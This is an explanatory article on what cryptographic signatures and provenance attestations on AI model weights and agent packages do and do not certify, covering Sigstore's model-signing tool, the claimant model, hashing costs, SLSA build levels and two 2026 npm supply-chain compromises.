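# What a cryptographic signature on model weights or agent packages certifies, and what it does not

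## Signatures, digests and the three kinds of claim

A cryptographic signature on an AI model is a short value, computed with a secret key, that accompanies the model's files. Anyone who downloads the files can use it to check whose key signed them and whether any byte has changed since. Linux distributions have signed their software packages for decades, and publishers of AI models have begun to do the same. The check does not establish where the model came from or what it does when it runs. Those claims need separate evidence, which is often signed too.

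### Files, digests and keys

An artifact is any file or set of files that someone publishes and others use. A published language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stored in one or more files. These come with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and gives each piece the number used for it in training. An agent package, such as a skill or plugin, is a bundle of instructions, scripts and reference files that extends what an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) can do. A person can read a skill but would learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights.

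A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and computes a short output of fixed length, the digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 256 bits long, whether the input is a one-line note or 200 gigabytes of weights. Changing one byte of the input changes the digest. Some different files must share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests. But nobody has published a way to find such a pair for SHA-256, so in practice files with the same digest can be treated as identical.

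A digest is useful only to someone who already has the right digest to compare it with. Software projects often record the digests of the components they depend on in a "lockfile". Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a match with the recorded digest shows that the bytes haven't changed since it was recorded, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with.

A signature ties the digest to somebody. The publisher generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. For an artifact with several files, the publisher first draws up a manifest, the list of the files with their digests, and signs that. Writing M for the manifest and s for the signature:

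s = Sign(private key, M)

Verify(public key, M, s) = accept or reject

The user's software runs Verify on the manifest, then recomputes the digest of every file on disk and compares it with the list. Both steps must succeed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format of this kind for models, in which one signature can cover weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets together. The files are signed together because separate signatures would let a user end up with this year's weights and last year's tokenizer, each validly signed by the same publisher, in a combination the publisher never released.

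A public key is only a string of bits, so the user also needs a reason to think it belongs to the publisher. A certificate is a signed document in which a third party, usually a certificate authority, vouches that a given key belongs to a given name.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, which it identifies by digest. Besides a list of files, it can include test results or a record of how the artifact was built. Because the signature covers the digest, nobody can take a good test result from one model and attach it to another.

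The last piece is the transparency log, a public, append-only record of signing events. A thief who has the private key could sign a malicious update and send it to one chosen victim, whose software would accept it. *How to design a verifiable system*, from transparency.dev, explains that with signatures alone, nobody else would see that this had happened. If the victim's software accepts only updates that appear in the log, the thief has to record the malicious update there, where others can see it.

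### Whether anyone can forge a signature

All of this assumes that nobody can compute a valid signature without the private key. That assumption depends on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve, and part of it came into doubt in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers) and to inventory the digital signatures they rely on. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name any algorithm. The two companies said that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected and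 that the public faces no immediate threat.

Engineers have since tried to infer from the advisory's wording which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the list of things to look for includes Ed25519 and, by implication, P-256, which both use 256-bit elliptic curves. Valsorda concludes that such curves are likely broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, that RSA and the larger curve P-384 might do as a stopgap, and that signers should move to the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so their presence in the new advisory would be unsurprising even without a new attack. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), leans towards Valsorda's reading and takes the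 continued approval of RSA as a hint that the AI systems have made no progress on factoring large numbers.

The public wording is not enough to settle this. Until more details are public, a signature that depends on a 256-bit curve is somewhat weaker evidence than it seemed in November. Digests look safe, since the algorithms Valsorda quotes from the advisory are all public-key algorithms, not hash functions. But even an unbreakable signature scheme would leave most of a user's questions about a model unanswered, because the problem is what people sign.

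### Three claims

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an open project, hosted by the standards body OASIS, with contributors from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) divides the claims that a person or organisation can sign about a model into three. In slightly simplified wording:

- Integrity: model X has this digest, as attested by identity A.
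- Provenance: model X came out of process P with inputs I, as attested by identity A.
- Generic property: model X has property P, as attested by identity A.

Integrity here means that the bytes are the ones A signed. Provenance is a record of who made the artifact, by what process and from what inputs. The third claim can carry behavioural assurance, meaning evidence from tests, audits or proofs about what a system does when it runs. It doesn't always do so, because property P could be a licence or a file format, which has nothing to do with behaviour. In CoSAI's own example, P is a benchmark score, so the signed claim does contain evidence about behaviour, but that evidence is only as reliable as the benchmark.

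The three kinds of claim differ greatly in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone who has the files can recompute a digest. A provenance claim is about a past event, usually inside someone else's data centre, and the finished weights don't show how they were made. A benchmark score falls in between. An outsider with the model and the test questions can rerun the test, but the test only samples the model's behaviour and may miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present).

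### The claimant model

CoSAI recommends thinking about all three kinds of claim through its claimant model. The producer of an artifact makes claims about it in signed attestations. The consumer first decides whether to trust the identity behind them, then checks the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the consumer lowers their trust in whoever made it. The signature makes the claim attributable, so the producer cannot easily disown it, and tamper-evident, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. The consumer still has to decide whether to believe the claim.

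The idea comes from the documentation of Trillian, Google's software for transparency logs, and the original has two more roles than CoSAI's summary. In Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a Claimant makes a claim, and a Believer relies on it to do something they would not do if it were false. A Verifier can check whether the claim is true, and an Arbiter acts on the Verifier's reports of false claims. Website certificates are the standard example. The certificate authority, as Claimant, claims that it is authorised to certify a particular key for a particular domain, and the browser, as Believer, relies on that claim when it connects. Only the domain owner, as Verifier, can tell whether the authorisation was real. If it was not, the browser's vendor, as Arbiter, can remove the authority from its list of trusted authorities.

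The missing roles matter because CoSAI's consumer withdraws trust "if it turns out" that a claim was false, and somebody has to be in a position to find out. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives the example of an imaginary phone maker, PhoneCo, which signs a manifest for each software update and puts it in a log. The manifest holds only a digest and a version number, but PhoneCo makes three claims by publishing it: that the update has this digest, that no other update has this version number, and that the update works correctly and contains no known means of attack. Only PhoneCo can say whether a digest in the log belongs to a genuine release. Anyone could look for duplicate version numbers. To check the last claim, a security company has to take the update apart and look for malware. Until somebody does these checks, the log gives little protection, since a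 thief with PhoneCo's key could log a fake manifest too.

The *Claimant model* from Sigsum, a project that builds logs for signed digests, treats the publisher of a plain signed digest as both Claimant and Verifier and identifies no official Arbiter. The only penalty for a false claim is damage to the publisher's reputation.

Trillian's documentation also requires that a claim be falsifiable. This rules out many claims a publisher might want to sign, such as "This model is safe", because there is no agreed test that could prove it wrong. The claim "This model refused 970 of the 1,000 requests in test set T" is falsifiable if other people can get T.

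A Believer can act on a claim first and rely on Verifiers to catch bad claims later, or wait until someone has checked it. According to Trillian, the choice depends on the stakes, and verification rarely gives a permanent yes or no because confidence in a claim can change as new facts emerge.

### How a false claim gets a valid signature

The Verify function above takes a public key, a manifest or other statement, and a signature. It does not check the training data, the test result or the publisher's honesty, so it can detect changes made to the statement after signing but not errors made before. If a model scores 19% on a benchmark and an employee types 91% into the attestation and signs it, Verify accepts the attestation. If the employee had signed the correct figure and someone else had then changed it to 91%, Verify would have rejected it.

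Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* distinguishes the statement, which is the data that carries the signature, from the claim, which is the assertion about the world that a reader can construct from it. Cryptography protects the statement, but the claim can still be false. The document lists several possible causes: bugs in the Claimant's software, human error, greed, a dishonest insider, pressure from a third party, and intruders who steal the signing key or change the procedures so that the Claimant unknowingly signs false claims.

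Public registries of software packages often sign whatever their users upload. Nesbitt (2026) observes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a release pushed with a stolen access token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. The signature shows only that the download matches the upload. CoSAI warns of a further risk with models, that an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. A signature made only at publication would then cover the altered weights. An attestation made when training ended would expose the change to anyone who compared the two digests, which is why CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible.

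CoSAI states that signing "does not inherently guarantee model performance, fairness, or robustness". The same document goes too far in suggesting that signing makes producers immune to negligence claims if something fails. It offers no argument for this, and the claimant model suggests the opposite, because a producer who signs a false claim leaves evidence of having made it.

### One download and its questions

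A user downloads three things from Larkfield, an invented publisher: the weights of a language model, the tokenizer, and a skill that lets an agent built on the model sort a folder of invoices. One signed manifest covers the weights and tokenizer, and another covers the skill. Every signature is valid. The user may still want to know the following.

| Question | Kind of claim that could answer it | Who could check the claim |
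|---|---|---|
| Are these the files that Larkfield signed? | Integrity | The user, by recomputing the digests |
| Do the weights and the tokenizer belong together? | Integrity, because one manifest lists both | The user |
| Is this the current version? | Property: a signed version number or date | The user, who must learn the latest number elsewhere |
| Which data and which earlier model went into the weights? | Provenance | Larkfield; an outsider only with great effort |
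| Did the skill's scripts come from the source code that Larkfield shows in public? | Provenance | Anyone who can repeat the build and compare |
| How well does the model read invoices? | Property, from a test | Anyone with the model and the test |
| Does the skill send the invoices anywhere else? | Property, from an audit | An auditor who reads the scripts and runs them |
| Does the model have a backdoor? | Property, from tests or a proof | Nobody, by testing alone, with certainty |

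The table does not cover two further questions the user has. The first is whether the key is really Larkfield's. All of Larkfield's claims assume that it is, but the answer comes from a certificate, which is somebody else's claim. The second is whether other people received the same files, which the user would check with a transparency log.

An old release with a known security hole keeps its valid signature, as Denis (2026) notes in *Minisign 2 is here*. Minisign, a small signing tool, lets the signer bind a date or version number to the signature, so a user who expects version 5 can tell that someone has supplied version 3.

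It also matters who A is. Larkfield is well placed to make the provenance claims because it has first-hand knowledge of how the artifacts were made, but it should not be the only judge of its own skill. CoSAI allows other parties to add attestations to the same artifact, so an auditor could also sign the claim about the invoices, which would give the user a second identity to weigh. The auditor's claim would cover only the digest that the auditor examined. An audit of the skill with some other model and a benchmark score for Larkfield's weights alone would not, even together, cover the combination that the user is about to run.

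## How model weights are signed and checked

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, launched version 1.0 of a free tool called model-signing. In June it published the tool's signature format as the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which gave model publishers a common signing format. The tool is part of Sigstore, an open-source project that issues signing certificates and keeps public logs of signatures.

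### From a folder of files to a signature

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented publisher, has a folder with three files and wants to sign them. The tool reads each file from start to finish and computes its digest, using SHA-256 unless Larkfield picks another hash function. It lists the results in a manifest. With digests shortened to four characters, the manifest looks like this:

| File | Digest |
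|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7c1e |
| config.json | e09b |
| tokenizer.json | 52ad |

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers that the tool then builds around this list. The innermost is a statement in a standard format called in-toto, with one field for the files and their digests and another for further claims about them. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the second field is meant for information from the model card (the document in which a publisher describes a model), but this is only planned so far.

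The tool signs the statement and puts it in an envelope with the signature, so Larkfield has one file to publish instead of two. The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a user needs to check the signature: a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with an entry from a transparency log. The tool saves all this as a small text file, named model.sig by default. The signature is "detached", meaning it is stored beside the model and doesn't change the model's own files.

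Larkfield could instead have packed everything into one block and signed that, as Linux distributions do with installation images. Red Hat objects that models are too big and change too often for this. After a correction to the configuration file, Larkfield would have to hash the whole block again, and a user who needed only the tokenizer would have to download the weights to check it. With a manifest, Larkfield must still sign again after every change, but it can reuse the digests of unchanged files.

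### Checking a download

The user gives the tool the folder, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The expected signer has no default, because only the user can decide whose models to accept. The tool checks that the signature is valid and comes from that signer, and only then compares the signed manifest with the files on disk.

Three users try to download Larkfield's model, and each has a different problem. The first user's damaged disk has changed one byte of the weights. The second user's folder contains an extra file, helper.py, that Larkfield never signed. The third user has downloaded an imitation made by somebody who altered the weights, wrote a new manifest and signed it under their own name.

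| Problem | Does the signature match the manifest? | Is the signer Larkfield? | Comparison with the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| One changed byte | Yes | Yes | Fails: the manifest lists 7c1e for the weights, the disk has b36f |
| One added file | Yes | Yes | Fails: all three listed files match, but helper.py is not on the list |
| Wrong signer | Yes | No | Not reached; the files would have matched |

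The imitation has a valid signature and matching digests, so a user who checked only those would accept it. A user can detect the imitation by comparing the signer's identity with the expected one.

The settings matter most when a file has been added. By default, the tool checks that the folder contains exactly the files in the manifest, so an extra file counts as a mismatch. But a user may have added the file, for example to keep notes on the model, and Sigstore's *Releases* records a later option to ignore files that the manifest does not list. With that option on, the second user's check passes, and helper.py stays in the folder unchecked.

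Red Hat demonstrated a fourth case, a missing file, by signing a small IBM model, Granite 3.2, deleting config.json and running the check again. The tool reported only "Signature mismatch", although the signature was intact and the problem was in the folder. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added the cause to such messages.

The user also has to trust the checking software. Sigstore's release notes for version 1.0.1 describe a bug in the previous version's command-line program. When a signature failed verification, the program also reported that verification had passed and returned a success status to the system. An automated pipeline that relied on that status would have accepted the model.

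### Whose key it is

A publisher using OMS can sign with a bare key, a certificate or Sigstore's "keyless" method, and the user has to trust different parties in each case.

A bare key has no name attached. The user must have received it by a reliable route and must trust Larkfield to keep the private half secret for as long as the key is in use. A self-signed certificate adds a name, but Larkfield wrote the name itself, so the user must still receive the certificate by a reliable route. Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage such certificates. If a certificate authority issues the certificate, the user can start from the authority's key instead of obtaining Larkfield's separately. However, the authority could certify the wrong person, and Larkfield must still protect a long-lived private key.

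Keyless signing does use a key, but nobody has to keep it. Sigstore's *Threat Model* and Sigstore's *Security model* set out the procedure:

1. Larkfield's employee logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming who has logged in.
2. The signing tool generates a fresh pair of keys in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
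3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the employee's account for a short time. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
4. The tool signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, which returns a signed timestamp.

The private key is never written to disk, so it cannot be stolen afterwards. If a user checks the model a year later, the certificate will have expired, but the signature is still accepted because the timestamp shows that it was made while the certificate was valid.

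The identity can also belong to an automated job, such as a build process on GitHub. The user then learns which process signed the model, but not which person.

In this scheme the user relies on more organisations. Sigstore's threat model goes through them one at a time and asks what an attacker who controlled each could do:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| One signer's account | Sign anything that account may sign |
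| The identity provider | Sign as anyone with an account there |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates in anyone's name |
| Rekor | Alter timestamps so that an expired certificate appears to have been valid |
| Sigstore's root keys | Impersonate all of Sigstore's services |

Five keyholders from different companies and universities look after the root keys, and the threat model recommends requiring signatures from three of them for root-level changes.

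The public logs are meant to make up for the longer list of trusted parties. If someone obtains a certificate in Larkfield's name, the certificate has to appear in Fulcio's log before users' software will accept it. Larkfield can find it there, but only if it checks. Fulcio does not monitor the log for anyone, and Sigstore warns that misbehaviour by its own services might go unnoticed if no third party monitors them. Bare keys and ordinary certificates leave no such record in Sigstore's logs, so Larkfield could not use the logs to notice a stolen key.

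Even when every party is honest, a valid keyless signature shows only that someone logged in as a given identity at a given time and signed the manifest. In the threat model's words, it does not show "whether you should trust that identity". Sigstore recommends that users write a policy specifying which identities may sign which artifacts and through which identity providers. For most people who download a model, that policy amounts to knowing one email address. They need to get it from somewhere other than the download page, because an imitator would put their own address there.

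The doubts about 256-bit elliptic curves that arose in December 2026 also affect this choice. The tool's instructions for signing with a bare key begin with a command that generates a key on P-256, one of the curves that Valsorda thinks are likely broken. Publishers who copied the command have such a key. For keys stored in hardware devices, version 1.1.1 accepts P-256, P-384 and P-521, so those publishers can move to a larger curve without changing tools, though they would have to sign their existing models again.

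### What hashing costs

Signing a manifest takes milliseconds, whatever the size of the model. Hashing is slower because the computer has to read every byte of the model, and the user has to repeat the hashing at every check.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, hashed GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.6 billion parameters that took up 8.6 GB in their tests. This took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that rate, a 100 GB model would take about five minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, also give "several minutes" for a model of that size with SHA-256. But they estimate elsewhere that 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The time depends on the processor, the disk and the hash function.

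Hashing time matters little to somebody who downloads a model once, because 100 GB takes more than 13 minutes to arrive at one gigabit per second and hashing adds only a few more. It matters to a company that wants to check a model every time it loads it onto a machine. Gan and Ghodsi argue that companies should do so because insiders can alter models already in storage, and they cite the case of an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

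Both papers propose moving the hashing to the GPU, where the model will run anyway. SHA-256 normally processes a file in order, with each step depending on the one before, so most of a GPU's thousands of processing units would sit idle. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, therefore uses a Merkle tree. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block independently. It then hashes the digests in pairs, halving their number each round, until one is left.

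Sentry's fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The top figure is for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function that runs slowly on ordinary CPUs. With SHA-256, for which many CPUs have special instructions, the speedup across all versions and models ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on the main test machine, and reached 52 times for GPT2-XL on an A100, a data-centre GPU. One version needed room for a second copy of the model because it first copied all the weights into a single block of GPU memory. The fastest version hashed the weights in place and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

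These gains are large, but the biggest model tested was GPT2-XL, which is tiny by current standards. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, target models above 100 GB and report that their method cuts the check from minutes to seconds. They give the speed of the connection between main memory and GPU as 32 GB per second, so moving 100 GB to the GPU takes at least three seconds. Models that don't fit into the GPU's memory have to pass through it in pieces.

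Replacing OMS's standard check with Sentry would also require both the publisher and the user to adopt the new scheme. Sentry hashes the weights in GPU memory using a tree, so its digest differs from the SHA-256 digest of the file on disk.

Hashing can be made faster without a GPU. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the standard tool can split large files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel, though this makes the manifest longer. It also supports BLAKE3, a hash function designed to run in parallel.

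### Who signs

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the publishers that have announced model signing. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signed versions have a badge on the model's page, and users can verify the signature themselves with NVIDIA's certificate. NVIDIA instructs them to download that certificate from NGC too. An intruder who controlled the site could therefore replace the model, signature and certificate together, so the check is more reliable if the user saved the certificate earlier or compares it with a copy from another source.

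NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. Google (2025) recommends signing during training, as CoSAI does. It also recommends checking the signature at every later step: when the model reaches a hub (a site that hosts models from many publishers), when a developer builds it into an application, and when somebody uses it as the starting point for another model. Google's advice applies only if the training infrastructure itself is trustworthy.

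Individual publishers on Hugging Face, a large public hub, have begun to sign their models. In October 2025, Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* that it had implemented signing for all the Command models it hosts there. IBM signs its Granite models without long-lived keys, using a company email address as the signing identity and its own identity provider. IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

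A hub could also sign models on its users' behalf. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposed this for hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face when version 1.0 of the tool came out, and Google tried it on Kaggle, which it owns. In the prototype that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, authors upload models as usual and the hub signs them in the background, using each author's hub account as the identity. The hub then checks the signature and shows a "signed" status on the model's page.

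If the hub acted as the identity provider, model authors would have nothing to learn, which is probably the only way to get most of them to sign. But according to Sigstore's own analysis, an attacker who controls the identity provider can sign as any of its users, so the signature would give little protection against a break-in at the hub. It would protect well against changes made after the model leaves the hub, and it would show which account uploaded the model.

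Companies that run models can automate the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a preview version of the tool, can sign and check models stored as container images, the packages such systems usually use for software.

These are mostly first steps by single companies, and several are experiments. While signing remains optional, a missing signature is only weak evidence of a problem, because an honest publisher might not sign. But Cohere and NVIDIA each sign all their models of a given kind, so their users should be suspicious of an unsigned model of that kind.

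### The limits of the check

Signature verification cannot detect a stolen key or a hijacked account. Keyless signing uses short-lived keys, but a thief can target the signer's account instead, and according to Sigstore's threat model, Sigstore does not handle account compromise. Sigstore recommends that signers protect their accounts with a second factor, such as a hardware key, but it cannot tell from the login protocol whether they have.

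The manifest may also leave files out. By default the tool skips files that the version-control program Git keeps in the folder, and the publisher can exclude others. Sigstore's documentation describes excluded files as ones that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher won't distribute, and its example excludes the README. The signer judges whether a file affects behaviour. Since version 1.1.0 the signature has recorded which files the signer left out, and the tool can skip the same files during verification. This prevents false alarms, but the user must read the list of exclusions to know what the check covered.

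The tool's developers have not decided which files to exclude from a model's signature. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed excluding files that contain signatures and attestations, so that auditors and others could add statements to a model's folder over the years without invalidating the original signature. In April 2026 the developers put the proposal on hold until they had a general approach to exclusions.

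A passing check applies to the files as they were when the tool read them. Spoczynski and Melara point out that after the processor checks the files, an attacker with access to memory could alter the weights while the computer copies them to the GPU. Hashing on the GPU reduces this risk, but eliminating it would take hardware that can prove nobody tampered with the check itself. They expect a future Intel technology to provide that proof and list it as unavailable on 2025 hardware. Gan and Ghodsi likewise assume that the user's own software is secure.

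Larkfield's signature also stops applying when someone makes legitimate changes to the model. Fine-tuning it or making a quantized copy (one that stores the weights at lower precision so it can run on smaller machines) produces a new file with a different digest. Whoever made the new file can sign it, but their signature would not show that the file came from Larkfield's weights.

Signatures on old versions stay valid under keyless signing too, because Sigstore designed its short-lived certificates to avoid the need for revocation. The log's timestamp shows when Larkfield signed, but verification does not include checking for a newer release or a warning. Sigstore suggests that small organisations keep a blocklist of withdrawn artifacts, which helps only those who keep it up to date.

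These checks require the user to have the model files. Many people use the most capable models only through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the provider's machines. They receive answers but not the weights, so they have nothing to hash. The provider may well check signatures internally, but users have to trust its word that the model answering today is the one it evaluated last month. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif notes that Sigstore's signatures cover model files at rest and not the outputs of a running model. Sharif proposes that providers sign each answer together with the version of the model that produced it. That would give users a record to hold the provider to, but it would be another claim by the provider, and users still could not recompute the digest.

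## Signed records of how an artifact was built

A user who has checked Larkfield's signature knows which files Larkfield released, but not how Larkfield made them. The user needs a provenance attestation to learn that. This is a signed record of the process that produced an artifact and of what went into it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF specification, sets out what these records should contain and grades how hard they are to fake. It is mainly about software, but publishers can apply it to any artifact.

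### What the record contains

The format that SLSA recommends is an in-toto statement, like the one inside a model signature. It identifies the finished artifact by its digest and then describes the build. Suppose Larkfield uses a hosted build service to turn the source code of its invoice skill into a package. The record might look like this, again with shortened digests:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
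| Subject: the output and its digest | invoice-skill.zip, 4d90 |
| Build type: the kind of process | Package a skill from a code repository |
| External parameters: what Larkfield asked for | Larkfield's public repository, main branch |
| Internal parameters: what the service set by itself | Two processors, 8 GB of memory |
| Resolved dependencies: files that the build used | Source code, version a81c; a library for reading PDFs, 03f7 |
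| Builder: who ran the build | The name of the build service |

SLSA calls such a service a build platform. The platform has a control plane, which customers should not be able to alter. When Larkfield requests a build, the control plane reads the parameters, fetches the first inputs and sets up an environment for the job. Larkfield's instructions then run in that environment, where they can do almost anything, including fetching more files. At SLSA Level 2 and above, the control plane then writes the record.

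The user therefore depends on the platform's honesty and on how much it could observe. According to *package v1*, the documentation of a software library for in-toto, the accuracy and completeness of the inputs are "implied by" the builder's identity. An earlier version of SLSA's format states that "there is no option but to trust the builder". The list of dependencies is the weakest part, because under SLSA its completeness is only best-effort and an entry doesn't have to give a dependency's version, licence or origin.

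A provenance record is useful only to someone who knows what it should contain. If Larkfield always builds the skill from its public repository on one particular platform, a user can reject a copy built on a laptop. SLSA cites an attack on Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools. The attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where Codecov's users downloaded its software. Provenance would have exposed the file because it hadn't been produced by the expected process.

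### What each level adds

Version 1.2 of the specification has four build levels, which SLSA's *Build* describes:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned or incomplete | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
| L2 | A hosted platform that runs the build and signs the record itself | Tampering after the build |
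| L3 | A hardened platform that stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Anyone can forge an L1 record. Forging an L2 record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. To forge an L3 record, an attacker would have to exploit a weakness in a way that SLSA considers beyond the abilities of most adversaries.

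The level depends on the platform, and a user can't determine it from a package's record alone. In SLSA's example, a security engineer studies how a platform works and decides the highest level for which to trust its signing key. Software can then check thousands of packages from that platform automatically, but all those checks depend on the engineer's judgement.

An early draft of SLSA had a stricter top level, with a complete list of dependencies and a build that other platforms could repeat bit for bit. Version 1.2 mentions these only as possible parts of a future L4. It adds a separate Source Track, which grades the evidence about how each version of the source code was produced, including whether a second person reviewed it.

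SLSA lists three things that the framework does not cover:

- **Code quality.** The levels don't show whether the developers followed secure coding practices.
- **Producer trust.** An organisation that makes malicious software on purpose can still have flawless provenance.
- **Transitive trust for dependencies.** An artifact's level is independent of the levels of the components inside it.

The last exclusion is deliberate. If an L3 package could contain only L3 components, no project could reach L3 until all its components had, and work would have to start with the oldest components, which are often the least risky. But the exclusion also allows Larkfield to publish an L3 skill that contains an L0 library for reading PDFs. A user who cares about the library has to look up its provenance separately, if it has any.

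### The TanStack packages

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications, distributed through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. The GitHub Advisory Database (2026) records that each package received two, a few minutes apart.

The malware ran when a developer installed an affected package. It stole credentials for cloud services and code repositories, and it added itself to other packages the victim maintained and republished them. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages. One of those packages was the official TypeScript client of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models.

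InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own account of the attack. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as any outsider can, and the project's automation ran it with more privileges than it should have had. This let the attacker leave altered files in a cache that automated jobs share to save time. When the maintainers later merged unrelated changes, the release pipeline loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code used the pipeline's own identity to publish compromised packages without needing to steal TanStack's npm credentials.

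The packages therefore came with valid provenance. According to SLSA's analysis of the incident, the attestations recorded that a machine hosted by GitHub had run the build, that the job belonged to TanStack's repository, and that it had used the project's release workflow (its scripted sequence of release steps) from the main branch. All of this was true. The signatures were genuine, and the digests matched the malicious packages. But the attestations did not show whether the code that ran inside the pipeline was the code TanStack meant to run.

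Several reports said that the packages had valid Build Level 3 provenance, and Unit 42 called this the first documented case of a worm (malware that spreads by itself) publishing such packages on npm. SLSA disputes this, arguing that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 because the builds run on a hosted platform that does not have to isolate one build from another. SLSA has an interest in this reading, since it means that Level 3 did not fail, but the specification supports it. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, and this attack worked by planting such entries.

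### What would have stopped it

SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack. That is probably right for this attack, but developers who move to Level 3 still have to trust somebody. On GitHub, they currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls it. Level 3 also doesn't make the source code or the build instructions safe, because a hardened platform will still build malicious code if somebody puts it in the repository.

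A stricter check by users would not have helped much. SLSA recommends that users require an attestation from the expected builder, not just any valid attestation, to catch packages made outside the normal pipeline. The TanStack packages came from the normal pipeline, so they would have passed.

The one visible anomaly was that both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, because the malware broke TanStack's tests. According to Unit 42, the workflow never reached its own publishing step. An alert for packages published during a failed run would have caught this, but the usual tools for verifying provenance do not check whether a run succeeded. SLSA estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic for detection alone, because outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, though warning users and removing the packages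 took longer. TanStack acknowledged that it learned of the attack from these researchers rather than its own monitoring, and that the malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had not broken the tests.

SLSA also recommends independent rebuilders, who build the same source on their own machines and so would not have used the poisoned cache. If the build is reproducible, they can compare their result with the published package.

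### The Red Hat packages

Three weeks later, an attacker achieved the same result by a simpler method. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that someone used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorised changes to several of the company's repositories. Unit 42 counted at least 32 affected packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. The account belonged to a Red Hat employee, and the changes bypassed code review. The packages again had valid provenance, because Red Hat's pipeline had built them.

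Red Hat removed the malicious versions from npm. In a 3 June bulletin, the company said customers did not need to act, although it was still checking whether any of its products had included the packages.

The malicious code came in through the source repositories, so isolating the builds from one another would have done little to stop it. SLSA's Source Track is a better fit for this kind of attack. If users had required signed evidence that a second person had reviewed each change, unreviewed changes should have failed the check. Few users can check all that evidence for every component themselves, so SLSA also defines a summary attestation, in which a verifier they trust checks the separate records and signs one overall result.

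### Recording how a model was made

Training a model resembles a software build in some ways. The training code corresponds to the source code, the datasets and any earlier model are dependencies, and the weights are the output. A SLSA record could therefore describe a training run with little change to the format.

Publishers often don't keep such records. According to Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), they rarely cryptographically bind their claims about data, code and build environment to the artifacts those claims describe. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research finding that models' dependencies are often implicit and poorly tracked. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, many of them modified copies of other models there.

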